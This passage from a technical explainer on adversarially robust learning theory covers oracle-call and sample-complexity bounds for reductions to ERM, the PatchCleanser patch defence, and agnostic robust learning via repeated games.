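The most important condition is the learner's accuracy, which explains why the bound does not apply to one exact ERM call on the whole inflated set. In the small instance, h₁, h₂ and h₃ all make mistakes in every group, so an exact learner given the full inflated set could not return any of them. The learner in the proof can return them because it is allowed error up to ε.

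Montasser and colleagues say that requiring the learner to be an ERM would not help. This is true if the size of each call is limited. Suppose an exact ERM returns the first classifier in the chain that fits all m0 submitted entries, and each classifier keeps a fraction 1/(2m0) of the previous one's mistakes. The next classifier then fits all the entries with probability at least 1/2, and the same argument gives a lower bound of log |U| / log(2m0) calls. With a million perturbations, the bound is five calls when m0 is 14 and two when m0 is 1,000. It falls to one only when m0 is about half a million.

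### Is the hard learner just a bad algorithm?

The first version of the theorem used a much simpler hard case with two inputs, one with many perturbations and one with none besides itself. The learner arranged the points on a line in random order and moved a threshold as little as its guarantee allowed. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Montasser and colleagues pointed out that a reduction could solve this case without the learner, by giving one label to the input with no other perturbations and the opposite label to everything else. The theorem excluded this solution only because it was limited to reductions that combine the classifiers the learner returns. The reviewer suggested that the lesson might simply be that nobody should build a reduction on such a bad learner.

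The published construction closes this loophole. The reduction may output any classifier, but the training examples give the correct labels only in their own groups, so a reduction that ignores the learner has no information about which labels are flipped elsewhere. The reviewer called the new bound "technically stronger and conceptually more compelling" and voted to accept the paper.

Part of the objection still holds. The learner in the published proof has the target built in from the start and could return it on the first call. Formally, it is a PAC learner for a class that contains only h*, which can be learned without data. Anyone free to choose the learner would choose a different one, and a second reviewer made a similar point about the first version. For cuts, two calls are enough however far the adversary can shift a number, as in the example with four numbers.

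The theorem therefore limits what a wrapper can guarantee for every learner, which is the kind of guarantee the reduction was meant to give. It is not evidence that robust learning is hard with a particular learner, such as the usual training procedure for a neural network. It also leaves open the case where the learner is already weakly robust, which the first reviewer found more interesting. Every classifier before the target h* has robust error 1, so a learner that guaranteed robust error below 1 on the training examples would have to return h* immediately. Montasser and colleagues list boosting from weakly robust classifiers as an open question.

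### Two inputs that d* − 1 classifiers cannot tell apart

Robust ERM is never wrong on a perturbation of the examples it receives, so the chain does not work against it, and the 2026 bound uses a different construction. For every d and every sample size m, Montasser builds classes with VC dimension d and the largest possible dual dimension, d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. On at least one of them, any learner that makes fewer than d* calls to robust ERM has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

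Let d* = 2b + 1, so that b = 2^d − 1. Every point in the construction has a sign and a list of at most b classifiers. Classifiers on the list label the point with the opposite of its sign, and all others label it with its sign. If 2b + 1 classifiers are split into two groups in any way, the smaller group has at most b members and fits on some point's list, so the points shatter them. Splitting 2b + 2 classifiers evenly would require a list of b + 1, and no point has one that long, so the dual dimension is exactly 2b + 1.

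Now suppose the learner has received 2b classifiers. Divide them into two halves of b. Take the positive point whose list is one half and the negative point whose list is the other half. Each returned classifier gives both points the same label, but every classifier that the learner has not received tells them apart. For d = 1, where b = 1 and d* = 3, the returned classifiers can be numbered 1 and 2:

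| Classifier | Positive point, list {1} | Negative point, list {2} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − |
| 2 | + | + |
| Any other, including the target | + | − |

A third classifier would reveal which point is positive. No other pair could then serve as a replacement, because two lists of length one hold only two classifiers in total.

The learner must also be unable to find the target or read the signs directly. To hide the target, each example has a random set of classifiers that fail on it. The set never includes the target and includes each other classifier with probability 1 − 1/(1000d*). The example's perturbations are all the points that have its sign and whose lists lie inside this set. With K = (1000d*)^(m+1) classifiers, more than 1000d* are expected to fail on none of the m training examples. The target is equally likely to be any of these, so the probability that fewer than d* calls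 return it is below 1/1000.

To hide the signs, the construction copies all the points into many blocks and shuffles each block separately. A new example almost certainly comes from a block that contains no training examples. The learner can evaluate its returned classifiers on every point there, but they agree on the special pair. There are four equally likely cases: either point may be the positive one, and the example may have either label. Whatever labels the learner gives the two points, it is wrong in exactly two of these cases. After small corrections, the expected robust error is just above 0.49. If the error exceeded 1/5 with probability below 1/3, its average could be at most 1/3 + (2/3)(1/5), or about 0.47, so the error must exceed 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

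One of these corrections concerns a leak of information about the signs. When several classifiers tie for the smallest robust error, the oracle's choice among them may depend on the hidden shuffles and so reveal something about the signs. Montasser limits the leak by counting the bits that the oracle's answers can carry. For d = 1 and m = 10, there are about 1.8 × 10^38 classifiers, so two answers carry at most 254 bits, while the construction has about 88 million blocks. The 2020 proof does not count the same leak, but the leak is harmless there too. In the small instance, three answers carry at most 6 bits, while there are 2^80 pairs of groups.

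The theorem holds "whatever the sample size" in the sense that the class is chosen after m. On a class built for m examples, the expected number of wrong classifiers that m + 2 examples fail to rule out is only 1/(1000d*), so a single call to robust ERM almost certainly returns the target. The perturbation sets also grow with m. For d = 1 and m = 10, each example already has about 10^38 perturbations. If |U| is fixed, one call is enough given about d log |U| / ε examples. The theorem rules out a guarantee that uses fewer than d* calls and a number of examples that depends only on the VC dimension, the dual dimension and the desired error.

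The bound also holds when the reduction calls exact standard ERM. In this construction, robust ERM can perform any standard ERM call, because the only allowed perturbation of each point in a block is the point itself, and all classifiers agree on the original inputs. Larger calls do not help, because the argument limits only the number of returned classifiers.

### Three calls are enough for standard learning

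In standard learning, an optimal learner now needs only a constant number of calls. For some classes, a single ERM call returns a classifier whose expected error is larger than optimal by a factor of order log(n/d). As *Majority-of-Three* recounts, Hanneke's first optimal learner removed this factor with about n^0.79 ERM calls on subsamples with carefully designed overlaps, or about 55,000 calls for a million examples. Larsen then proved that bagging needs only on the order of log(n/δ) calls.

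The majority vote of three needs only three calls, one on each of three equal parts of the data. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy bound its error by 10^7 (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant is enormous, but the dependence on d, n and δ is optimal. The parts must not overlap. An earlier scheme by Simon trained the three classifiers on the first third, the first two thirds and all of the data, and *Majority-of-Three* gives a case where this overlap increases the error by a factor of order log log(n/d).

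In standard learning, the extra calls remove a logarithmic factor from an error that already goes to zero, but in robust learning, too few calls can leave a constant error. For example, when d = 10, d* can be 2,047, and then 2,046 calls to robust ERM may still leave a robust error above 1/5.

### Where the bounds do not meet

The table compares the best known guarantees with the worst-case lower bounds. It omits constants and terms in log(1/δ), and ε now stands for the robust error of the final classifier.

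| Learner in each call | Examples that suffice | Examples needed | Calls that suffice | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ERM | d/ε | d/ε | d* | d* |
| Exact ERM, calls of any size | d/ε | d/ε | d* | d* |
| Error up to 1/3 | d d* log d* / ε | d/ε | d* log d* × (log n + log \|U\|) | the larger of d* and log \|U\| |

For robust ERM, the number of examples and the number of calls are both known up to constants, except for the log(1/δ) term in the number of calls. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that the lower bound on examples carries over from standard learning, because standard learning is the special case without perturbations.

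Two gaps remain for a learner that is only approximately right. Its sample bound contains an extra factor of d* log d*, which no lower bound shows to be necessary. The upper bound on the number of calls is roughly d* times log |U|, but the lower bounds require only the larger of d* and log |U|, so they do not rule out a reduction that makes about d* + log |U| calls.

The dependence on |U| alone is known up to a constant factor. In the 2020 construction d* is 2, so bagging with ZeroRobustLoss needs a number of calls proportional to log n + log |U|. But the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ greatly. For 1,000 examples with a million perturbations each, one run of ZeroRobustLoss makes 2,322 accepted calls, or 352 with the step size that aims for a bare majority. The lower bound for the same number of perturbations is 8 calls.

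## Perturbation sets too large to list

The number of calls in ZeroRobustLoss grows only with log |U|. Montasser and colleagues find this acceptable, since log |U| is the number of bits needed to write down one perturbation. They worry more about memory and running time, which grow with |U| itself. In practice, perturbation sets are often infinite and defined by a rule, such as a maximum change per pixel, so they can't be stored as a list. The reduction then needs another way to access the adversary.

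### Drawing perturbations by weight

Boosting uses its weights mainly to draw entries at random. A sampling oracle can do this without a list of the entries. It takes an input x and an energy function E, which assigns a number to every possible input. It can draw a perturbation z from U(x) with probability proportional to e^(E(z)), and it can measure the total weight of U(x).

Suppose boosting has accepted the classifiers g₁ to g_t. Before rescaling, an entry that c of them label correctly has weight e^(−2αc). For a perturbation of a positive example, the correct answer is positive, and for a perturbation of a negative example it is negative. Two energy functions therefore reproduce all the weights:

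E⁺(z) = −2α × (number of classifiers that label z positive),

E⁻(z) = −2α × (number of classifiers that label z negative).

To draw an entry, the reduction picks a training example with probability proportional to the total weight of its perturbation set, using E⁺ for positive examples and E⁻ for negative ones. It then queries the oracle for a perturbation of that example under the same energy function. It only has to store the t classifiers.

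In the earlier example with perturbations a, b and c of one positive input, the first classifier mislabels only a and the second mislabels only b. So E⁺ is −2α at a and b and −4α at c. With e^(−2α) = 0.8825, the weights are 0.8825, 0.8825 and 0.779. Dividing by their sum gives 0.347, 0.347 and 0.306, the weights boosting requires in round 3.

The oracle that Montasser and colleagues define returns the weight of U(x) as a share of the total weight of all possible inputs. That total can differ between E⁺ and E⁻, so the shares for positive and negative examples may not be on the same scale. An oracle that returns the unscaled weight of U(x) avoids this problem.

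The reduction must also check each classifier's weighted error, which it can estimate from further draws. If A's target error is 1/4, about 4,000 draws are enough to distinguish this from an error above 1/3, with a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake. For 1,000 examples with a million perturbations each, computing the error exactly would take a billion evaluations per round.

Random draws under the boosting weights can't confirm that the final vote has no mistakes, but draws under a different energy function can. Let E(z) be ln |U| + 5 wherever the vote mislabels z, and 0 elsewhere. If even one perturbation fools the vote, a draw returns such a perturbation with probability above 99%. A sampling oracle can therefore serve as a mistake oracle, so it is at least as hard to build. According to *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, a perfect mistake oracle is generally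 intractable even for simple perturbation sets.

Sampling is easy for cuts. A set of t cuts divides the number line into at most t + 1 stretches, and the weight is constant on each stretch, so the oracle can pick a stretch and then a number within it. Neural networks do not usually divide their inputs into so few regions.

### How many attacks a standard learner may need

Adversarial training uses an attack procedure as a mistake oracle. The obvious way to use such an oracle with a standard learner is to train, attack the resulting predictor, add the perturbed example to the data and train again.

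This loop can be very slow. Suppose 0 is a negative input and 1,000,000 is a positive one, which the adversary can lower to any whole number down to 1. The rule for cuts starts with the cut at 1,000,000. The oracle may return any mistake, so it may return 999,999, which moves the cut there, then 999,998, and so on. The loop then takes a million queries, one for each perturbation, to reach the cut at 1 and confirm that no mistakes remain.

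Montasser and colleagues claim that no reduction can avoid |U| queries in general, even if A is an ERM with VC dimension 1. Their proof sketch takes two inputs with opposite labels and randomly divides 2k other points between them, giving each k perturbations. The ERM returns thresholds along a hidden order in which all negative points come before all positive ones. They argue that a query reveals the label of at most one point and that a call moves the threshold by at most one place, so correcting k mistakes takes about k rounds. The claim about calls has a gap, because if the reduction submits a negative point from the middle of the negatives, the ERM must also label every point before it negative, and a single call can expose half of the negatives.

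For deterministic reductions, a different argument does give a linear bound. Let the inputs 0 and 2^k be labelled negative and positive, let C be the class of cuts, and suppose the reduction knows all this. The adversary decides which numbers between 0 and 2^k are perturbations of which input only as the reduction makes its queries, and it keeps an interval of undecided numbers.

Suppose the reduction asks whether a predictor g is robust on the input 0. If g labels some number in the lower half of the interval positive, the oracle returns that number as a perturbation of 0, and the numbers above it remain undecided. If g labels the whole lower half negative, the oracle reports no new mistake, and the adversary uses only the lower half from then on. Queries about 2^k work the same way, with the halves and the labels exchanged. Each query leaves about half of the current interval undecided,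 so at least one number remains after k − 1 queries. The adversary assigns it to whichever input makes the final predictor wrong. Some cut still labels every perturbation correctly, and neither input has more than k + 1 perturbations. The reduction therefore needs at least |U| − 1 queries.

Random queries can avoid this bound. The reduction can submit a predictor that is positive only on a small random set of undecided numbers, including about one perturbation of 0. If the oracle returns that perturbation, it and every smaller number must be negative, which settles half of the remaining perturbations of 0 on average. The reduction then needs only on the order of log |U| queries. This has limited practical use because common attacks follow gradients and would not find the few isolated points where such a predictor is wrong. The 2021 paper on unknown perturbation sets asks whether an oracle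 should have to accept any predictor, however complex.

### Replacing the standard learner with an online learner

An online learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts each label and then learns the correct one. Its mistake bound M is the largest number of mistakes it can make on any sequence that some classifier in C labels correctly, however long the sequence is. PAC learning does not guarantee a finite M. If one exists, Montasser and colleagues show that a mistake oracle is enough and that |U| no longer matters. Their algorithm assumes that the learner changes its classifier only after a mistake:

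1. Start with the online learner's initial classifier.
2. Take the next training example and ask the mistake oracle whether the current classifier is robust on it.
3. If the oracle returns a perturbation, give it to the online learner with the example's label, and continue with the updated classifier.
4. Stop when one classifier has been robust on (1/ε) log(M/δ) examples in a row.

On robustly realizable data, some classifier in C labels every returned perturbation correctly, and each one is a mistake by the current classifier. There can be at most M of them. The learner therefore produces at most M + 1 classifiers. One with robust error above ε survives step 4 with probability at most δ/M, so the chance that the algorithm returns a bad classifier is about δ. The numbers of training examples, calls to the learner and attack queries are each at most

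2 (M/ε) log(M/δ).

Montasser and colleagues apply this to OR functions on strings of n bits. Each function is positive if at least one bit in a fixed subset is 1. The online learner starts with the OR of all n bits. When it wrongly labels a string positive, it removes every bit that is 1 in that string. None of these bits can belong to the true function, since otherwise the string would be positive. Each mistake removes at least one bit, so M = n.

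For n = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 2 × 2,000 × ln(10,000), or about 36,800. The actual numbers are lower. The online learner makes at most 100 updates, so it produces at most 101 classifiers. Step 4 requires 185 robust examples in a row, so these classifiers use at most about 18,700 examples, and each example takes one query.

To see how little |U| matters, suppose the true function is just the first bit and the adversary may change all the others. Every string then has 2^99 perturbations, a 30-digit number, but the mistake oracle is still easy to build. Given a negative example, it sets to 1 any of the other bits that the current function still uses. If it sets only one each time, the learner removes one bit per attack and reaches the true function after 99 attacks.

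### Bounds in terms of the Littlestone dimension

The best possible mistake bound for a class C is its Littlestone dimension, L. This is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree, with an input at each branching point and a branch for each label, in which every path matches some classifier in C. L is never smaller than d and can be much larger. Cuts on the numbers from 1 to n have d = 1, but L is about log₂ n, because an adversary can choose inputs by binary search and make the learner wrong on each one. Cuts at arbitrary real numbers have infinite L.

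The 2021 paper gives two algorithms for robustly realizable data. CycleRobust goes through the training set repeatedly, updating an online learner after each successful attack, until the classifier is robust on every example. It needs on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples and L times as many queries. For the OR functions with n = 100, this gives about 2,100 examples and 209,000 queries with the constants set to 1. Because CycleRobust reuses examples, it needs fewer than the algorithm that stops after a streak, but it makes more queries.

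The other algorithm, RLUA, removes L from the number of examples, which is of order d d*² / ε up to logarithmic factors. It runs CycleRobust on every subset of a certain size and then boosts the results, so the number of queries contains the factor

2^(O(d² d*² log² d*)) × L.

For d = d* = 10, the power of two has more than 15,000 digits even if the hidden constant is 1. The paper left open whether a polynomial in d and d* could replace this power.

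In 2026, Montasser showed that bagging can run CycleRobust on each bootstrap in place of robust ERM. The number of queries this takes is L times a polynomial in d and d*. For example, for cuts on numbers with 1,000 binary digits, L is about 1,000 and d = d* = 1. With the constants in the sample bounds set to 1, CycleRobust alone needs about 20,000 examples and 20 million queries to reach a robust error of 5% with 99% confidence. Bagging with 48 bootstraps needs about 110 examples and at most 5.4 million queries.

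The factor L is harder to remove. For every class, the 2021 paper constructs a distribution for which every learner needs at least ½ log₂(τ − 1) queries on some perturbation sets. Here τ is the largest number of classifiers in the class that behave like successive cuts on some sequence of inputs. For cuts, this lower bound is of order L. For other classes, the paper relies on τ being at least about log₂ L, so for L = 1,000 it shows only that at least two queries are needed. If L is infinite, so is τ, and no fixed number of queries is enough for all perturbation sets. A class is therefore robustly learnable with a mistake oracle alone exactly when it is online learnable. Learners that know more about the class and the perturbations can do better. For halfspaces, the paper mentions an algorithm based on the ellipsoid method whose number of queries depends on the numerical precision.

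All these guarantees assume that the oracle never misses a mistake. With an imperfect attack procedure, the 2021 paper obtains a bound of order (L/ε) log(L/δ) on examples and queries. The resulting classifier is only guaranteed to withstand that procedure, so a stronger attack may still fool it.

Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, studies a setting where the adversary chooses the original examples as well as their perturbations. In each round, the learner sees only the perturbed input, predicts its label, and then learns the original input and the true label. If the learner knows the perturbation sets, the best mistake bound is the depth of the deepest tree of a modified kind, in which each branching point has two inputs that share a perturbation. This depth can be much smaller than L. For example, if every input can be perturbed into any other, only constant classifiers can be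 robust, so a single mistake reveals the label of every input. If the learner knows only that the perturbation map belongs to a finite family, Ashkezari proves bounds that grow with the logarithm of the family's size.

Research on local queries reaches a similar conclusion about online learning, but under a different definition of robustness. This definition compares the prediction on an altered input with that input's true label, instead of the original input's label. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) discusses learners that can request the labels of points near their training examples. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* reports a lower bound for such learners and also considers a stronger query, which checks a classifier on a whole region and returns a counterexample if there is one. The number of these stronger queries again depends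 on mistake bounds from online learning.

### Covering many perturbations with a few

A short list of perturbations can sometimes replace a huge one. In a patch attack, the adversary replaces all the pixels in one square anywhere in an image. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of an image of 224 by 224. With three colour channels of 256 levels each, there are 256^3,072 possible patches for each position, a number with 7,399 digits.

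Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, defend against such patches by blanking out parts of the image. They choose a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. A masked image in which the patch has disappeared is identical to the unaltered image under the same mask, so the patch's content no longer matters. The defence works in two rounds:

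1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one, and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the answers under these pairs agree, return that answer.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common answer from the first round.

The defence labels an image correctly, whatever the patch, if the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly under every pair of masks. Let m* be a mask that covers the patch. The classifier is then correct under m* alone and under every pair that includes m*. A unanimous first-round answer must therefore be correct, and so must a unanimous second-round answer, because m* is one of the second masks. If the most common first-round answer is wrong, the answer under m* differs from it. The second-round answers for m* are all correct, so m*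 passes that round and the defence never returns the wrong answer in step 3.

The classifier therefore has to be robust only to pairs of masks. A smaller number of masks requires larger ones. If neighbouring masks are s pixels apart, a mask must be s − 1 pixels wider than the patch to leave no gaps. For the patch of 32 by 32 pixels this gives:

| Masks | Width of each mask in pixels | Pairs of masks | Most of the image that two masks can hide |
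|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 10 | 65% |
| 36 | 64 | 666 | 16% |
| 144 | 48 | 10,440 | 9% |
| 37,249 | 32 | 694 million | 4% |

With 36 masks, 1,000 training images have 666,000 masked versions, which are few enough to list. Boosting on that list takes 1,502 rounds. Boosting on the patches would take about 1.9 million rounds, and there are too many patches to store. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*, point out that the robust error against patches is at most the robust error against the masking operations, so a guarantee for masks also holds for patches.

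The defence must also mask and classify each image many times in use. In the worst case, the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of masks, reaching about 1,300 for 36 masks. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant whose worst case grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but it is less accurate on unaltered images.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the defence classified 83.9% of unaltered test images correctly. For 62.1% of the test images, it was certified to give the correct answer despite any patch covering 2% of the pixels. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes the method as the state of the art for certified patch defence with one label per image. The method relies on the attack being confined to a small region. If the adversary can change every pixel slightly, only a mask over the whole image would remove the perturbation.

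## When no classifier in the class is perfectly robust

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that some classifier in C has zero robust error, which may not be true for real data. An agnostic learner should instead achieve robust error close to OPT, the lowest robust error of any classifier in C.

### Counting mistakes instead of examples

On robustly realizable data, one call to an exact ERM on the inflated set does the work of robust ERM. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example where the same call fails badly because no classifier is perfect. It has n positive examples near 1 and n negative examples near −1, each with n perturbations, and the classifiers are cuts. For n = 1,000, the perturbations lie as follows:

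| Examples | Perturbations of each |
|---|---|
| 999 positive | one at 0, the other 999 at 0.75 |
| 1 positive | all 1,000 at 0.75 |
| 999 negative | all 1,000 at −0.75 |
| 1 negative | all 1,000 at 0 |

A good cut has to separate −0.75 from 0.75, so the only open question is how to label 0.

| Label of 0 | Mislabeled perturbations, out of 2 million | Examples open to attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
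| negative | 999 | 999 | 49.95% |
| positive | 1,000 | 1 | 0.05% |

ERM labels 0 negative because this makes one fewer mistake. For general n, ERM's robust error is (n − 1)/(2n), while the best cut's is 1/(2n). The gap arises because ERM minimizes the number of mislabeled perturbations, whereas robust error is the fraction of examples with at least one mislabeled perturbation. A classifier that makes all its mistakes on one example therefore has much lower robust error than one that spreads slightly fewer mistakes over many examples.

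With k perturbations per example, the best classifier mislabels at most a share OPT of the inflated set, and ERM mislabels no more than that. By the earlier bound for a single call, ERM's robust error on the training set is therefore at most k × OPT. The example nearly reaches this bound: k = n there, and ERM's robust error is k − 1 times OPT.

ERM would have chosen the right cut if the perturbations at 0 had been given slightly more weight in the 999 positive examples. ZeroRobustLoss shifts weight in this way, but it would never finish on this data because the point 0 occurs with both labels.

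### A separate set of weights for each example

Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, treat the problem as a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a mixture of classifiers by assigning a probability to each classifier in C. For each training example, the adversary assigns a probability to each of the example's perturbations. The learner's loss is the chance that a random classifier from the mixture mislabels a random perturbation of a random training example. The value V of the game is the lowest loss the learner can guarantee. V is at most OPT on the training set, because the learner could give the most robust classifier probability 1.

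Their algorithm plays this game repeatedly:

1. Give every perturbation of every example the weight 1.
2. Within each example, rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Call ERM on the inflated set with these weights.
4. Multiply the weight of each entry that the returned classifier mislabels by 1 + η, where η is a small positive number.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are T classifiers.

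The important difference from α-Boost is in step 2. α-Boost can move weight from one example to another, so weight accumulates on examples that no classifier gets right. Here every example keeps a total weight of 1, and only the division of that weight among its perturbations changes. An example that no classifier gets right therefore adds 1 to the learner's weighted error in every round, and never more.

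In the example with n = 1,000, suppose η is 0.0177. In the first round, labeling 0 negative mislabels perturbations with a total weight of 999 × 0.001 = 0.999, while labeling it positive mislabels a total weight of 1, so ERM again picks the wrong cut. Step 4 then raises the weight of the mislabeled perturbation in each of the 999 positive examples. In the second round, labeling 0 negative would mislabel a total weight of about 1.017, so ERM switches to the robust cut. This cut makes mistakes only on the negative example whose perturbations all lie at 0. Their weights grow equally and rescaling cancels the change, so ERM returns a robust cut in every later round. The majority vote has a robust error of 0.05%.

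Step 3 requires more than the standard learner A can guarantee, because C may contain no classifier that labels the weighted data perfectly. An agnostic standard learner, which comes within some ε′ of the best classifier on any distribution, could replace the exact ERM. It would receive entries drawn at random according to the weights, and the final bound on the loss would grow by ε′.

### Why the weights find a good mixture

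The proof compares the weight of one perturbation with the total weight of its example, much like the proof for α-Boost. Leave out the rescaling, so that the total starts at k. If the classifier from round t has weighted error F_t on this example, step 4 multiplies the total by 1 + ηF_t. A perturbation that M of the T classifiers mislabel ends with weight (1 + η)^M. This cannot exceed the total, so

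(1 + η)^M ≤ k (1 + ηF₁)(1 + ηF₂) … (1 + ηF_T).

Now take logarithms, using ln(1 + η) ≥ η − η² on the left and ln(1 + a) ≤ a on the right. After division by ηT, and because M/T is at most 1, this gives

M/T ≤ (average of F_t) + η + (ln k)/(ηT).

The last two terms are equal when η = √(ln k / T), and they then sum to 2√(ln k / T). This sum bounds the regret, which is how much more the adversary could have gained by fixing the best perturbation of each example in hindsight.

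The inequality holds for every perturbation, including the one that fools the most classifiers. Averaged over the training examples, it says that

average share of wrong voters at the worst perturbation ≤ V + 2√(ln k / T).

V appears because ERM is run after the weights are known, so the weighted error of its classifier in each round is at most the loss that the best mixture can guarantee against all weights.

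In the published proofs, η depends on the total number of mistakes at the worst perturbations, which is known only after the run. Setting η = √(ln k / T) requires only k and T and gives the same bound.

### The factor 2

So far the bound is about a classifier drawn at random from the T that ERM returned. If the learner makes a new draw for each input, and the adversary has to choose the perturbation before the draw, the chance of an error on a training example is at most OPT plus the regret, on average. A majority vote is a single classifier that the adversary can study in advance. When the vote is wrong at some perturbation, at least half of the voters are wrong there. An example that counts as a full error for the vote may thus count as only half an error for the random voter. Hence

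robust error of the vote ≤ 2 × (average share of wrong voters at the worst perturbation).

Ahmadi and colleagues combine these steps into a guarantee for fresh examples. With enough training data and

T = 32 ln k / ε² calls to ERM,

the majority vote has robust error at most 2 × OPT + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For k = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 this takes about 22,100 calls. A million perturbations per example would only double the number, but ε = 0.01 would multiply it by a hundred.

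With 22,100 calls, the regret is about 0.035, and the majority vote doubles this to 0.071. That leaves 0.029 of ε for the error from generalizing from the training set to fresh examples. The paper's accounting limits the regret to 0.025, which would require twice as many calls. The theorem still holds with the stated number of calls, because a training set larger by a constant factor makes up the difference.

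A majority vote can have a higher robust error than any of its voters. Suppose there are 101 voters and 1,010 examples. On 101 of the examples, some perturbation fools 51 voters at once, and these failures are spread evenly, so each voter fails on 51 examples. Each voter then has a robust error of about 5%, but the majority vote has a robust error of 10%. Averaging the classifiers' scores can also increase robust error. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) constructs two linear classifiers whose average has a higher robust error than either of them, and proves that choosing between classifiers at random never gives a higher robust error than the worst one.

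Voting can also achieve a robust error much lower than OPT. In the earlier example with one input and perturbations a, b and c, each available classifier mislabels one of the three, so OPT is 1 and the bound 2 × OPT is useless. A random choice among the three classifiers is wrong at any given perturbation only a third of the time, so V = 1/3. The robust error of the vote is then at most 2/3 plus twice the regret, and this bound is below 1 after 159 rounds. With one training example, the robust error must be 0 or 1, so it is 0.

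Keeping the random choice would avoid the factor 2, but it does not suit every use. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the masking defence needs one classifier that is right on all pairs of masks at once. An adversary who can submit the same input many times could also wait until the random draw picks a classifier that gets it wrong. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) studies how to make randomized robust classifiers deterministic in general, and shows that a majority vote over a number of draws proportional to log |U| is enough to keep the robust error closely related to that of the original classifier.

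For a hard task, the factor of 2 in the bound 2 × OPT + ε can make the guarantee weaker than what ordinary training already achieves. The masking defence on ImageNet used plain ERM training and left 37.9% of the images uncertified. With ε = 0.1, the bound is lower than this only if OPT is below about 14%.

Ahmadi and colleagues also consider inputs divided into g groups and ask for a low robust error in every group. One of their examples is a driving video, where an average error of 1% could be dangerous if all the errors fell on neighbouring frames. An outer loop shifts weight towards the groups with the most errors and runs the whole repeated game in each round. For a majority vote over the resulting votes, they state a bound of 2(OPT_max + ε) on the robust error in every group of the training set, where OPT_max is the lowest worst-group robust error in C. The proof has a gap, because it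 assumes that the robust error of each inner vote is at most the average share of wrong voters, when it can be up to twice that share. One can repair this by computing the group weights from the shares of wrong voters and taking a single majority vote over all the inner classifiers.

### How the bounds on calls and examples shrank

The algorithm has hardly changed since 2015, but the bounds on what it requires have changed. Feige and colleagues proved that T = 4m ln k / ε² rounds are enough for a training set of m examples. With 100,000 examples, k = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 276 million calls.

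The factor m appears because the proof adds up the losses of all examples, whereas robust error is an average. Averaging cancels m, leaving 4 ln k / ε² rounds, or about 2,800 calls, to find a mixture whose robust error on the training set is within ε of the best.

This history explains why the 2020 paper by Montasser and colleagues criticizes the earlier method for needing a number of calls that grows faster than |U|, on the order of |U| log² |U|. They take this figure from a 2019 paper by Attias and colleagues, which extended the method from finite to infinite classes with a number of training examples proportional to |U| log |U|. Substituting that number for m in the 2015 bound gives |U| log² |U|. The criticism was fair given the bounds available at the time, but the algorithm does not need that many calls. Once the factor m is removed from the bound, the number of calls grows only with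 log |U|.

The bounds on training examples changed as well. For a finite class of |C| classifiers, the 2015 paper asks for

(1/ε⁴) log(|C|/δ) examples,

which is about 184,000 for a million classifiers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The proof replaces a large mixture by a small random sample of its classifiers. The sample has to match the mixture at all k perturbations of an example at once, so the bound seems to need another factor of order log k.

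Ahmadi and colleagues allow any class of finite VC dimension d. Their bound combines the earlier bounds on the VC dimension of majority votes and of the robust-loss class. In the agnostic setting, estimating every robust error to within ε takes a number of examples proportional to the dimension of the robust-loss class divided by ε². With T of order ln k / ε², the total is of order

d (ln k)² / ε⁴ × ln(ln k / ε²) + ln(1/δ) / ε².

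This bound grows far more slowly with k than the 2019 bound, but it is still large. For d = 10, k = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and a hidden constant of 1, it is about 31 million examples. A single call to robust ERM would need about 7,000 by a similar calculation, because its output is one classifier from C instead of a vote among thousands. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that they need more examples in exchange for using only a standard ERM.

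### Boosting on the largest realizable subset

Another method, which Montasser and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes the factor 2 by reducing the agnostic problem to the realizable one. It first finds the largest subset of the training examples on which some classifier in C has zero robust error. It then uses a learner for the realizable case to build a vote that is robust on the whole subset. The vote can fail only on the discarded examples, and their share of the training set equals the lowest robust error that any classifier in C achieves on it. The vote therefore does at least as well on the training set as the best classifier in C.

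With robust ERM, finding the subset takes one call, because the examples on which the returned classifier is robust form a subset of the largest possible size. In 2026, Montasser combined this step with bagging, whose guarantee for realizable data then applies to every sample from the subset. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Call robust ERM once on all n training examples and keep those on which the result is robust.
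2. Run α-Boost on the kept examples, with bagging as the learner in each round. Bagging only has to reach a robust error of 1/3 with probability 2/3.
3. Return the majority vote of the votes from all rounds.

Unlike ZeroRobustLoss, this boosting procedure assigns weights to whole examples. A round counts as correct on an example only if its vote is right at every perturbation. If more than half of the rounds are correct on an example, the final vote is also right at every perturbation. The perturbation sets can therefore be infinite, as long as there is a way to check whether a vote is robust on a given example.

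The resulting classifier has robust error at most

OPT + O( √( (d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, after O(d* (log n + log(1/δ))) calls to robust ERM. Neither |U| nor d* appears in the error bound. Each boosting round needs only about d examples, and there are about log n rounds, so the compression size is roughly d log n, and the compression bound multiplies this by log n. The square root appears because the vote may fail on some training examples, and estimating an error rate that is not close to zero takes more data.

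For d = 10 and an excess error of 0.1, this comes to about 140,000 examples if the hidden constant is 1. The repeated game needed about 31 million examples for k = 1,000, and its guarantee was weaker, at 2 × OPT + 0.1.

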